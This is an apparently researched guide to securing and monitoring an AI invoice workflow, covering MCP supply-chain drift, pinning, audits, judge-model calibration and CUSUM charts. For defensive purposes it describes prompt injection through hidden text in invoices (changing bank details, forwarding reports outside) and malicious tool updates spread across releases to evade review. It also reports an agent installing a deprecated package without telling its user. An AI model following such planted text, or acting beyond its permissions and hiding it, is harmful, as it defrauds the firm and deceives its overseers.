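Innocent changes are so common that a malicious one can easily go unnoticed. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry. About 51% had changed their description, software packages or network address, and 41% had made at least one such change without changing any identifier. The study also found that 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but users who had already installed these servers received no notice.

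*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) reports that 75% of registry entries never changed over 89 days. That figure includes servers that have published only one version, which the 51% excludes, so the two figures don't conflict. The servers that Kraishan found to have changed make up 21% of the whole registry. Neither study could track changes to the tools, because the registry doesn't record their definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) examined tools and found that later versions had modified 32.5% of the original ones and removed 22.1%.

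There is no reliable estimate of how many tools are malicious. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions and found none, though the search would miss disguised ones. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 running servers reachable from the internet and listed 47 under tool poisoning, the category for such instructions. The results may differ because the studies examined different servers or because they detected and classified problems differently.

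### Instructions hidden in incoming documents

An attacker can also leave the components unchanged and put instructions in the material that the workflow reads. This is called indirect prompt injection, and *MCPThreatHive* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with the first demonstration. The invoice workflow is exposed because anyone who knows its email address can send it a document. An invoice might contain text, perhaps invisible to a person, that tells the model to record different bank details. Such an invoice could arrive six months after the trial, even if the model, prompt and tools have not changed since.

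A useful new feature can make a hidden instruction more dangerous. Ameur and colleagues tested this with an inbox containing a hidden instruction to forward reports to an outside address. At first, the reporting tool could send only to the user's own team. After an update let it copy other recipients, the report went to the outside address. The "agent" was a script that always obeyed, so the test shows what the permissions allowed, not how often a real model would comply.

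The bookkeeper can add to the trial a few test invoices that contain harmless hidden instructions, such as an instruction to write a certain word in the comment field. If the workflow follows even one, the firm shouldn't let it run unattended with access to anything valuable. If it follows none, that is weaker evidence, because a real attacker can try other wordings.

### Freezing components with a hash

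A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file will almost certainly produce a different code, so the firm can store the hash of each approved component and refuse to run any component whose hash has changed. The same method works for a tool's description and schema, which the software can check every time it connects to the server.

Pinning a version number is weaker, because a package usually relies on other packages that can still change. In a test by the security company Corelight, a server pinned to one release ran with 15 different sets of packages over five weeks (Zorz, 2026, *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*). Of its 69 packages, 23 changed, including one that handled encryption. The program that started the server ignored the project's lockfile. Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool?* explains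 that a good lockfile names the exact version of every package, including the packages that other packages need, and that some lockfiles also store hashes.

Corelight then froze five servers properly, installing each once from a lockfile with hashes and turning off updates. The servers started 457 times over the next two weeks, and the list of installed packages matched the original every time.

The firm can't use hashes to check code that runs on someone else's computer. If the vendor hosts the text-recognition service, the firm can check the tool's description but not what the service does with each invoice. Pinning a model version has a similar limit, because the provider can still change its servers. In staged tests by Ameur and colleagues, none of the rules they compared caught an attack that changed a tool's behaviour but left its definition the same.

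### Frozen versions and security updates

A frozen component also keeps its security flaws. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions it would otherwise have installed that day, and some of these were important for security.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that researchers at Glow Labs found four serious vulnerabilities in MCP servers whose maintainers had stopped supporting them. One let a hidden instruction run any program on the user's computer, although the user had approved only web browsing. The maintainers don't plan to fix it. Pinning such a server would preserve the flaw indefinitely, so the firm should replace the server.

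For supported components, the firm can freeze the current version, check daily for published vulnerabilities and treat each update as a planned change. Someone reads what has changed, runs the probe invoices on a test copy and then freezes the new version. The software company Docker follows a similar process for its catalogue of MCP servers. Two AI systems review each proposed change, but people make the final decision, partly because malicious code can contain hidden instructions for the AI reviewers.

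Waiting before installing routine updates gives others time to discover an attack. Zorz notes that hijacked releases may be available for only minutes or hours, so a week's delay would avoid many of them. A week wouldn't have been long enough for postmark-mcp, whose entry in the malware database appeared nine days after the malicious version was released. An update that fixes a serious flaw shouldn't wait a week, so the firm has to weigh the risk of the known flaw against the risk of an unfamiliar release.

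### Asking for approval again

The software can suspend a tool when its definition changes and require a person to approve it again, but it is hard to decide which changes should require approval. Ameur and colleagues applied several rules to 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published over 21 months, and counted how often each rule would have required new approval for an existing tool.

| Rule | When it asks | Requests |
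|---|---|---|
| Pin everything | Any change to the description or inputs | 2,004 |
| Pin the inputs | Any change to the inputs | 1,197 |
| SchemaCaps | The tool may accept a new field or value | 645 |
| Compatibility | Old requests might stop working | 617 |

The compatibility rule requires reapproval least often, but it silently accepts 412 changes that let a tool take new kinds of input. At least 76 compatible changes added or widened an input that affected what the tool could do, such as where it could send data. These changes were concentrated in a few servers, so the count doesn't give a general rate.

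SchemaCaps, the researchers' own rule, stops all 412 while generating only slightly more requests than the compatibility rule. But it ignores descriptions, so it would also accept the kind of change Invariant Labs warned about. Pinning everything is probably better for the invoice workflow. At the study's average rate, a firm with three servers would receive about seven requests a month. That is manageable if someone reads them, though Ameur and colleagues warn that even 645 requests may lead people to approve without looking.

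An unattended workflow should stop using the suspended tool and pass the affected invoices to the bookkeeper. If it opened an approval window instead, no one would be there to respond, and a whole day's invoices could be held up.

### Limiting permissions and destinations

Because some attacks will get past these checks, the firm should also limit the damage an altered component can do. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that an installed skill can act with all the agent's authority. If the agent uses the bookkeeper's own account, a malicious skill can do whatever she can do. A separate account that can only read one mailbox and create ledger entries exposes much less.

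The workflow also shouldn't have permission to install tools. Help Net Security described a session in which an agent looked up a package, read that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user.

A list of permitted destinations restricts where data can go. The list for the invoice workflow might include only the model's provider, the mailbox and the ledger. If one of the workflow's servers moved to another host, the connection would fail and someone could investigate. But data can still leave through a permitted service. The postmark-mcp package copied mail to an extra recipient, and the firm's normal mail service might well have delivered the copies. To prevent that, the mail service would have to reject unapproved recipients.

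The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* goes further and calls tight containment the only real countermeasure. It reports that OpenClaw's skill registry began scanning every active skill daily after researchers found hundreds of malicious ones, but that the scanner can't catch targeted prompt injections. Containment also has limits. A workflow allowed to write bank details to the ledger can write the wrong ones, which is another reason to have a person approve payments to new accounts.

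### Why error rates miss a targeted attack

Suppose an attacker alters one invoice a month so that the payment goes to the wrong account. With 2,000 invoices a month, the average number of wrong entries rises from 40 to 41 and the error rate from 2% to 2.05%. No chart of monthly error rates could distinguish this from chance. If the bookkeeper checks ten random invoices out of each day's 100, she has a 10% chance of checking the altered one that month. Her chance of having checked at least one altered invoice wouldn't pass 50% until the seventh month.

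The probe set is no more useful, because an attack aimed at one supplier's invoices won't affect the test cases. If a tool only copies data to an outsider, every ledger entry may be correct, and even checking all 2,000 would find nothing.

The firm therefore needs alarms that respond to a single event, such as a new bank account, an unfamiliar email recipient, a connection to a new host or a hash that no longer matches. The evidence should come from the bank, mail service or network rather than from the suspect tool. Postmark told people who had used the fake package to check their email logs. *ChainWatch* (2026) notes that MCP doesn't require any log of tool calls, so the firm has to set up logging in advance.

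*MCP-38* (2026) also lists a tactic in which an attacker spreads a change over several updates, none of which looks alarming. One update might add an optional recipient, another might make the tool fill it in by default, and a third might change the default address. A reviewer who sees only what changed since the previous version may approve all three. Comparing each new version with the version the firm originally tested shows the combined change.

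## How to measure output quality without checking everything

Checking all 100 invoices a day would use up much of the time the automation saves, so the firm needs quicker ways to tell how often its workflow makes mistakes. The table starts with the one that measures correctness most directly.

| Signal | In the invoice workflow | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Audit sample | A bookkeeper works out the right entry for a few random invoices | Errors outside the sample |
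| Exact check | A program tests whether the totals add up and the account code exists | Wrong entries that obey every rule |
| Later outcome | A supplier disputes a payment | Recent errors, and errors that nobody has a reason to report |
| Judge model | A language model grades every entry | Errors that the judge doesn't recognise |
| Indirect sign | Output length, retries, cost, or the number of entries that staff edit | Errors that leave these numbers unchanged |

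### Exact checks

An exact check is a rule that an ordinary program can apply with a definite result. Besides adding up the totals, the program can confirm that every required field is present, that the account code is on the current list and that the invoice number isn't already in the ledger. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) uses earlier studies to put the rough cost per thousand outputs at one cent for exact matching, $10 to $50 for a judge model and over $1,000 for people. At that cost, the firm can run exact checks on every entry.

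It should also rerun them on the probe set after each change to the prompt, because an edit that helps one task can harm another. In Commey's tests of two small models, stricter instructions about the output format improved data extraction. But adding general rules to one model's prompt reduced its passed cases from 26 of 30 to 9 on a task that required citations.

A check can be exact and still test the wrong thing. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build checks for a model that extracted names from tweets. One check rejected any output that contained a hashtag symbol. This suited a participant who wanted "#Nike" changed to "Nike", but not one who wanted the name left out. The invoice firm could make a similar mistake by checking that the recorded amount appears somewhere on the invoice, since an entry with the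 net amount instead of the gross would pass.

### Later outcomes and indirect signs

Complaints are good evidence of individual errors but a biased measure of the error rate. A supplier underpaid by €500 will probably write to the firm, but one overpaid by the same amount may not. Suppliers don't see the account code, so they can't report errors in it. Rao and colleagues report a similar concern about user feedback from a workshop participant, who expected most people to ignore automatic surveys and those who did answer to be unhappy.

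Complaints also arrive late. Suppose the firm pays after 30 days and the supplier complains two weeks later. By then the workflow has processed about 3,000 more invoices. If its error rate had risen from 2% to 6%, these would include about 120 additional wrong entries.

Indirect signs of quality, such as retries and staff edits, are available immediately, and a sudden change in them is worth investigating. If retries double, a tool may be failing. Staff edits are more informative because somebody has seen a problem, but the number of edits also falls when people stop checking the output.

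Normal monitor readings are weak evidence that output quality is unchanged. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared two versions of a model that scored research proposals, one from before an update and one from after. The new version gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, so it had almost stopped distinguishing between them. Yet its replies were of ordinary length, a program could read all of them, and each gave reasons specific to the proposal. A monitor that tracked only length and format would have missed the failure.

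### Random audits

In an audit, the bookkeeper works out the right entry without seeing the workflow's answer, then compares the two. A program should choose the invoices at random after the workflow has processed them. If the bookkeeper chooses, she may favour short invoices or ones that look odd. Nobody can correct for this afterwards, because nobody knows how likely each invoice was to be chosen.

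Suppose a reviewer audits five of each day's 100 invoices, which takes about 15 minutes. If two of the 100 have wrong entries, there is a 90% chance that she finds neither, and if six do, there is still a 73% chance that she finds none. If one of the five is wrong, the estimated error rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 72%, meaning that the method used to calculate this range includes the true rate in at least 95% of samples. One day's audits are therefore almost useless for estimating the error rate, although any error she finds is worth correcting and tracing to its cause.

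After a month she has 100 audits. If she finds two errors, the estimated error rate is 2%, with an interval from 0.2% to 7.0%, or between 5 and 141 wrong entries among the month's 2,000. If she finds six, the estimate is 6%, with an interval from 2.2% to 12.6%. The two intervals overlap widely, so even a month of audits may not show whether the error rate is 2% or 6%. To estimate a 2% rate to within one percentage point, she would need about 750 audits, or seven and a half months at five a day.

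The firm should record the interval along with the estimate. A participant in the NIST workshops described recording uncertainty as "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored." Someone who sees only "2% in May, 4% in June" may look for a fault when chance is enough to explain the rise.

### Auditing risky invoices more often

The firm can randomly sample risky invoices for audit at a higher rate than others if it weights the results by volume, as it did in the trial.

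Suppose 80% of invoices are ordinary, meaning they come from regular suppliers in the usual layout, and 20% are risky. The workflow gets 0.5% of the ordinary invoices and 8% of the risky ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 2%. Each month, the bookkeeper audits 50 of the 1,600 ordinary invoices and 50 of the 400 risky ones, so each audited ordinary invoice represents 32 invoices and each audited risky one represents eight.

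If she finds four errors, all in risky invoices, she estimates 4 × 8 = 32 wrong entries, or 1.6% of the month's total. In general, the estimate is

error rate = Σ (group's share of volume) × (errors found in group ÷ audits in group),

where the sum runs over the groups. The program has to record each invoice's group when it draws the sample. If it puts some invoices in the wrong group, the estimate is less precise but still right on average, as long as every invoice had a known chance of selection.

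With these error rates, the 100 weighted audits are about as precise as 160 drawn with equal chances, and they are better at revealing a problem with risky invoices. If the overall error rate rises to 6% because the workflow now gets 28% of risky invoices wrong, the bookkeeper can expect to find 14 errors among them in a month instead of four. But if the rise comes from ordinary invoices, she can expect to find only two or three more errors, compared with four more from 100 audits drawn with equal chances. So the firm should keep a substantial share of its audits for ordinary invoices.

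### Judge models and their errors

A judge model is a language model that grades the workflow's output. The firm gives it the invoice, the accounting rules and the proposed entry, and asks whether the entry is right. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) calculates that a strong judge costs about $0.0016 per call. At that price, checking a month of invoices would cost about $3. The real cost would probably be higher, since an invoice with its rules may be longer than the short texts in Li's tests.

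A judge makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong entries that it flags, and its specificity is the share of right entries that it leaves alone. The share of all entries that it flags is

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate),

where the true rate is the share of entries that are wrong.

Suppose a judge with 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity checks 100 entries a day. When two entries are wrong, it flags on average 1.4 of them and 2.9 of the 98 right ones, or 4.3% of all entries. When six are wrong, it flags 4.2 of them and 2.8 of the right ones, or 7.0%. The flagged rate therefore rises by only about 60% when the true error rate triples.

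If the firm knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

A flagged rate of 4.34% gives a corrected rate of 0.0134 ÷ 0.67, or 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. In the 2025 paper, a correct answer is the positive result, so "sensitivity" there means what this section calls specificity.

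When errors are rare, the estimated error rate depends heavily on the specificity used in the formula. If the firm uses 97% but the judge's specificity is really 95%, the formula turns a true error rate of 2% into an estimate of 4.9%. If the specificity is really 99%, the estimate is −0.9%, which is impossible.

The firm has to estimate both rates from a calibration set, a collection of entries that a person has already marked as right or wrong. Lee and colleagues calculate how the uncertainty in these estimates carries over to the result. In the notation of this section, the variance is approximately

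[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² c(1 − c)/R + p² s(1 − s)/W] ÷ (s + c − 1)²,

where f is the flagged rate among n judged entries, p is the corrected error rate, s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity, and R and W are the numbers of right and wrong entries in the calibration set. With 2,000 judged invoices and 100 calibration entries of each kind, the 95% interval around an estimate of 2% would extend roughly five points either way before cutting it off at zero. The same approximation gives 2.7 points for 100 ordinary audits, so the firm would learn more from a simple audit of half as many invoices.

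Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so the firm should use most of its calibration labels on correct entries. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten correct and ten incorrect entries, then using those results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

They also work out when a corrected judge is more precise than an audit using the same number of human labels, assuming the judge can grade an unlimited number of outputs. The judge's advantage is greatest when about half the outputs are wrong. At a 2% error rate, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need both to be above 98% to beat the audit. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, did better than human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so. A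 model's general reputation therefore can't tell a firm whether it will be a useful judge of invoices.

### How accurate current judges are

Judges often approve bad work. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) used 14 models to check feedback that models had written on 366 faulty programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge that caught 25% of wrong entries and accepted 96% of correct ones would flag 4.4% of entries if the firm's error rate were 2%, and only 5.3% if it rose to 6%. Reading an invoice is a different task and newer models may do better, but these results are a good reason to test a judge on wrong entries. Overall agreement with the bookkeeper is a poor measure of whether a judge catches errors, because one that approved everything would still agree on 98% of the firm's invoices.

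The same judge's accuracy can also vary greatly with the subject and with the model it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures judges by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags right and wrong answers equally often. On mathematics questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 when grading one model's answers and 0.67 when grading another's. On biology questions, it scored 0.18 and 0.53.

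If the firm replaces the workflow's model, it can't assume that the judge's old sensitivity and specificity still apply. Fiedler shows that sharing one calibration between two models can make a corrected comparison rank the worse one higher with high statistical confidence. Because the correction divides by J, a small difference in calibration has a large effect on the result when J is low.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that repeated judgments add little when their errors are correlated. Stronger judges were less biased by the order and length of answers, but still somewhat biased. In the invoice workflow, the judge's errors can also be correlated with the workflow's. If text recognition drops a page and both read the incomplete text, both may accept the wrong total, so the judge should receive the original document where possible.

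### Combining judge scores with audits

Prediction-powered inference combines judge scores for every output with human labels for a small random sample. The human labels provide the estimate, and the judge's scores adjust it for an unusually easy or difficult sample. In a refined version called PPI++, the calculation is

error rate = audited error rate + λ × (flagged rate among all entries − flagged rate among audited entries),

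where λ determines how much the judge counts.

Suppose the bookkeeper finds two errors in 100 audited entries. The judge flagged 5% of those entries, but only 4.3% of the month's 2,000. Her sample probably contained slightly more errors than average, so the estimate should be a little below 2%. With λ = 1, as in the original method, the estimate is 1.3%, and with λ = 0.32 it is 1.8%.

For a judge with 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity, the best value of λ is 0.32. It cuts the variance by about 20%, which makes 100 audits as informative as 125 without the judge. Setting λ to 1 would increase the variance by about 74%, so the firm would do better to ignore the judge. If the judge had 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, the best λ would make 100 audits as informative as about 300.

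This also partly answers the question of how to balance automated monitoring with human checks, which Rao and colleagues list as open. The firm can calculate how many audits its judge is worth and decide whether to maintain the judge or spend a few more minutes a day on auditing.

If the audits are a fresh random sample of the same month's entries, a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it much. The judge's mistakes affect audited and unaudited entries alike, so they largely cancel out. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true value about 95% of the time, even with poor judges.

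### When the judge itself changes

Judge models get updated and replaced, just as the workflow's model does. If the flagged rate rises, either the workflow has got worse or the judge has become stricter.

Zhang and Yang compared successive versions of judges from three model families on research proposals and found no pattern of newer versions being stricter. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma model seemed stricter on specially chosen test cases, but the difference was much smaller and uncertain on the wider set. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score. If a pipeline had used these scores to select the best 30% of proposals, 59% of that selection would have changed. The fault was specific to the task, since the same model could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones.

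*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports similar results for essay grading. All five version changes it tested altered how severely the judges graded, with no consistent direction even within one model family. Measured agreement also clearly changed in four of the five. It improved from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by a larger amount with Sonnet 4.6.

Li separates changes in the judge from changes in the workflow by using an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled outputs that the current judge grades repeatedly. A decline in the workflow can't affect these saved outputs, so if their grades change by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed. In Li's experiment, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge moved scores by only 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the workflow.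 When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

An anchor set tests the judge, while a probe set tests the workflow by running it again on old invoices. For its anchor set, the invoice firm could save 200 entries from the trial and have the judge grade them every week. A random 200 would contain only about four wrong entries, too few to measure the judge's sensitivity, so the firm should add more wrong entries from its records or create some by changing codes and amounts.

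Before switching to a new judge, the firm can grade the same anchors with both versions. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 calls for this test and a different response to each result:

- If nearly all outputs get the same score, the firm shouldn't use the new judge for this task.
- If the order of the outputs changes by more than it does between repeated runs of one version, the firm has to grade old outputs again before comparing them with new ones.
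- If the order stays the same but all scores move up or down, a simple adjustment is enough.

For a judge that only answers "right" or "wrong", the equivalent is to measure its sensitivity and specificity again.

### When the bookkeeper's standard changes

People also change their criteria as they grade, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them discover what their criteria are. Their participants graded results from the tweet task with a tool that suggested criteria and wrote checks. Some added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted the ones they had. Two at first rejected any list of names that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept lists in which most items were proper nouns. One twice gave a bad grade to an output they considered acceptable, to stay consistent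 with earlier grades.

The study was small and qualitative, so it doesn't show how common or large such changes are. But an unannounced change could distort an audit just as the finance director's new rule for software subscriptions would. In May, for instance, the bookkeeper might accept hotel bills booked entirely as travel, then decide in July that breakfast belongs under meals.

Later papers disagree on whether such changes are desirable. *Who Validates the Validators?* treats them as a normal part of learning what good output is, and suggests regrading old outputs after revising the criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether evaluators are improving their criteria or fitting them to the outputs they happen to see. It treats this as a greater concern for experts, whose reactions to an output could alter criteria they had based on their knowledge, than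 for ordinary users, whose role is partly to react. Li avoids the problem within the anchor set by freezing the human labels, but those labels become wrong if the firm actually adopts a new standard.

For bookkeeping, the firm can let criteria change during the trial and then settle them in writing. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought everyone should review at least 20 examples before choosing criteria. After the trial, the bookkeeper should record each new decision with its date and an example.

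To detect changes in her grading that she hasn't noticed, a program can add one old invoice to her audits each day and hide her earlier verdict. After a month, she has graded 20 invoices twice. If she now rejects several entries that she once accepted, stricter grading may explain part of any rise in the error rate. The firm can then decide which rule applies and re-mark the old entries, as it would after a deliberate change.

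### Estimating accuracy without right answers

Right answers for deployed systems are often late, expensive or unavailable, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues. But it is impossible in general to estimate accuracy from the invoices and entries alone, because concept drift can change the right answers while the invoices and entries stay the same.

Suppose the firm doesn't know whether a new tax rule applies to 4% of its invoices. The error rate could then be 2% or 6%, with the same invoices, entries and confidence scores either way. An estimate based only on these data would be the same in both cases, so it would be wrong by at least two percentage points in one of them. More unlabelled invoices wouldn't help, nor would a judge given only the old rule.

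The firm can make an estimate if it knows that something has stayed the same. For example, if it can assume that the error rate within each kind of invoice is unchanged, it can multiply each old rate by the new volume of that kind, as in the covariate shift example. But the estimate will be too low if the new invoices of some kind are harder than the old ones.

Methods that use old human labels also depend on assumptions. Lee and colleagues list what each method requires:

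| Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Use the judge's flagged rate as it is | The judge flags as many entries as are actually wrong |
| Use the old audit result | The error rate hasn't changed |
| Use prediction-powered inference with old audits | The gap between the flagged rate and the true rate hasn't changed |
| Correct for sensitivity and specificity | Neither of these has changed |

If the workflow gets worse but the judge still recognises right and wrong entries as well as before, only the last method remains unbiased. If the new errors are of a kind the judge can't recognise, the judge's sensitivity has fallen and that method fails too. Fresh random audits require none of these assumptions, which is a strong reason to continue them even with a good judge.

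Even without labelled data, the firm can prove that some outputs are wrong. Commey describes metamorphic testing, which checks whether inputs with the same meaning produce consistent outputs. For example, the firm could process an invoice once as a PDF and once as a scan. Assuming the invoice has only one correct account code, at least one output is wrong if the codes differ. Similarly, if two different workflows disagree on 5% of invoices, their error rates must add up to at least 5%, so the worse one gets at least 2.5% wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that the codes are correct, because both workflows could make the same mistake, such as booking office chairs as travel.

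## Statistical tests for a change in quality

Once the firm has regular audit results, it needs a rule for when to investigate a rise in errors. Two errors in one day's five audits could be chance or the start of a long decline in quality. A rule that requires more evidence raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change.

Statisticians measure both sides of this trade-off with the average run length, which is the average number of observations before an alarm. It should be long while nothing has changed and short after a change, when it measures the detection delay.

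### Why daily tests raise too many false alarms

Suppose the bookkeeper checks all 100 entries every day and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each day. With a steady 2% error rate, that means raising an alarm at five or more errors. She then has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in a month of 20 working days, and can expect about 12 in a year.

False alarms become more frequent with each additional monitor. If the firm runs ten independent monitors and each raises a false alarm once in 200 days, it will get one about every 20 days. The 5% level suits a single planned test, such as a comparison of two prompts. A monitor that runs every day needs a much stricter limit or a different kind of test.

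### Shewhart charts

A Shewhart chart, the oldest kind of control chart, plots each day's result and signals when it falls outside fixed limits. These are usually three standard deviations either side of the normal average:

limits = μ ± 3σ.

With 100 checked entries a day and a 2% error rate, the average is two errors a day and the standard deviation is 1.4. The upper limit, three standard deviations above the average, is 6.2, so seven or more errors in a day trigger an alarm. At the 2% rate, such an alarm occurs by chance about once in 246 days. If the error rate rises to 6%, the alarm takes two and a half days on average to go off.

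The chart tests each day separately, so six errors a day for a week would never trigger it. This matters more when the samples are small. With five audits a day, an alarm requires two errors in one day. If the error rate rises to 6%, the alarm takes an average of 31 working days to trigger, because the errors usually fall on different days.

### Exponentially weighted averages

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) combines each new result with the earlier ones. The update rule is

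z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_(t−1),

where x_t is today's result and λ is the weight it gets. With λ = 0.2, today's result counts for 20%, yesterday's for 16%, the day before's for 12.8%, and so on. After the first few weeks, the limits are

μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)),

where L sets how strict they are. They are closer together than those of a Shewhart chart because an average varies less than a single day's result.

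In the example with 100 checks a day, λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938 give an upper limit of about 3.4 errors. If the daily average rises from two errors to six, the EWMA will average 2.8 after one day and just above the limit after two.

### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running score of the evidence for a change. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. In the general form that Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives, the update rule is

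S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln(f₁(x_t)/f₀(x_t))),

where f₀(x_t) is the probability of the new result if nothing has changed, and f₁(x_t) is its probability after the change that the firm wants to detect. A result that fits the change better raises the score, and one that fits normal operation better lowers it. The chart signals when the score reaches a threshold h.

The score can't go below zero. Without this rule, a year of good results would build up a large negative score, and the workflow would have to perform badly for a long time before the score returned to zero.

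*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the average number of observations each chart needs, assuming normally distributed measurements and a CUSUM tuned to detect a change of one standard deviation.

| Size of change, in standard deviations | Shewhart | EWMA (λ = 0.2) | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
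| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The Shewhart chart is the fastest at detecting very large changes, while the EWMA and the CUSUM are far better for small, lasting ones. The EWMA and the CUSUM perform almost equally on these smaller changes, so the firm can choose the one it finds easier to explain. Bourazas notes that a CUSUM has the shortest delay for the change it is tuned to detect, among all charts with the same average time between false alarms. People often run a CUSUM and a Shewhart chart together.

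### CUSUM on audited invoices

To detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 6%, the bookkeeper needs only two numbers:

- **For each wrong entry:** add ln(0.06/0.02) = ln 3 = 1.10.
- **For each correct entry:** subtract ln(0.98/0.94) = 0.042.

She starts the score at zero, never lets it go below zero, and raises an alarm when it reaches 4. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the same formulas for monitoring surgeons, with a bad patient outcome in place of a wrong entry.

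About 26 correct entries cancel the effect of one error on the score. At a 2% error rate, errors are on average 50 audits apart, so the score usually returns to zero before the next one. At 6%, they are about 17 audits apart and the score climbs. If the score starts at zero, four errors trigger the alarm when no more than nine correct entries come between the first error and the last, and five errors trigger it when no more than 35 do.

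At a 6% error rate, the average gain per audit is

0.06 × 1.10 − 0.94 × 0.042 = 0.027.

Dividing 4 by this gives 150 audits, which is too many because the score can't go below zero. The usual correction gives 113, which is too few because the last error typically carries the score past 4. Accounting for both effects gives an average delay of about 129 audits.

At a 2% error rate, the score would fall by an average of 0.0189 per audit if it could go below zero. A standard approximation for the average number of audits between false alarms is

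(e^h − h − 1) ÷ 0.0189,

which gives about 2,600 for h = 4. This again ignores the overshoot. The fuller calculation gives about 4,000.

| Audits a day | Threshold | Average delay in working days | Wrong entries made before the alarm | Working days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 26 | 155 | 800 |
| 20 | 4 | 6.5 | 39 | 200 |
| 20 | 5.4 | 9 | 54 | 800 |

With five audits a day, the firm would take just over five weeks to detect that its error rate had tripled. By then the workflow would have made about 155 wrong entries, and the bookkeeper would have seen about eight of them. Auditing 20 invoices a day takes an hour instead of 15 minutes and reduces the delay to about a week. It also makes false alarms four times as frequent, unless the firm raises the threshold to 5.4, which lengthens the delay to nine days.

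These are averages, and a particular alarm may come much earlier or later. The CUSUM makes good use of a small sample. If the firm lowers the threshold to 3, false alarms become about as frequent as on the Shewhart chart for five audits a day, but the average delay is 18 working days instead of 31.

The delay is also longer for smaller changes. At five audits a day, the alarm comes after about 24 audits, or five working days, if the error rate jumps to 20%, but after about 800 audits, or eight months, if it rises only to 3%. The score rises on average only when the error rate is above 3.7%, so a firm that needs to detect a rise to 3% should recalculate both weights for that change and do many more audits.

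After an alarm, the chart also helps to date the change. Bourazas suggests estimating that the change began at the first observation after the score was last at zero. If that observation is from 12 May, the firm can look for a new prompt, supplier or model version around then.

### Choosing the threshold

The firm can set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms it will accept. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) shows how to simulate a hospital's results and find the threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm in a year to 5%. The invoice firm does five audits a day, or about 1,200 a year, so a threshold of 4 gives it a 26% chance of a false alarm in a year. A threshold of about 5.7 would reduce that to 5% but increase the average delay to 38 working days.

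This calculation is only as accurate as the baseline error rate. Six errors in 300 shadow runs give an estimate of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. If the true rate was 3% all along, a CUSUM set up for 2% will raise a false alarm about every 800 audits instead of every 4,000. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) addresses this problem for yes-or-no results.

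*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a remedy by Gandy and Kvaløy, who widen the limits enough to give the intended time between false alarms with 90% confidence. In an example with 100 baseline measurements, L rises from 2.94 to 3.38. They found that this delays detection only slightly. However, a longer baseline is still needed when errors are as rare as 2%.

Errors that arrive in clusters also cause false alarms. Bourazas gives the example of a CUSUM designed for one false alarm in 200 observations, which gives one every 38 if each observation has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. In the invoice workflow, errors could cluster if one supplier sends ten invoices with the same difficult layout on the same morning. Drawing the audits from the whole day's invoices reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

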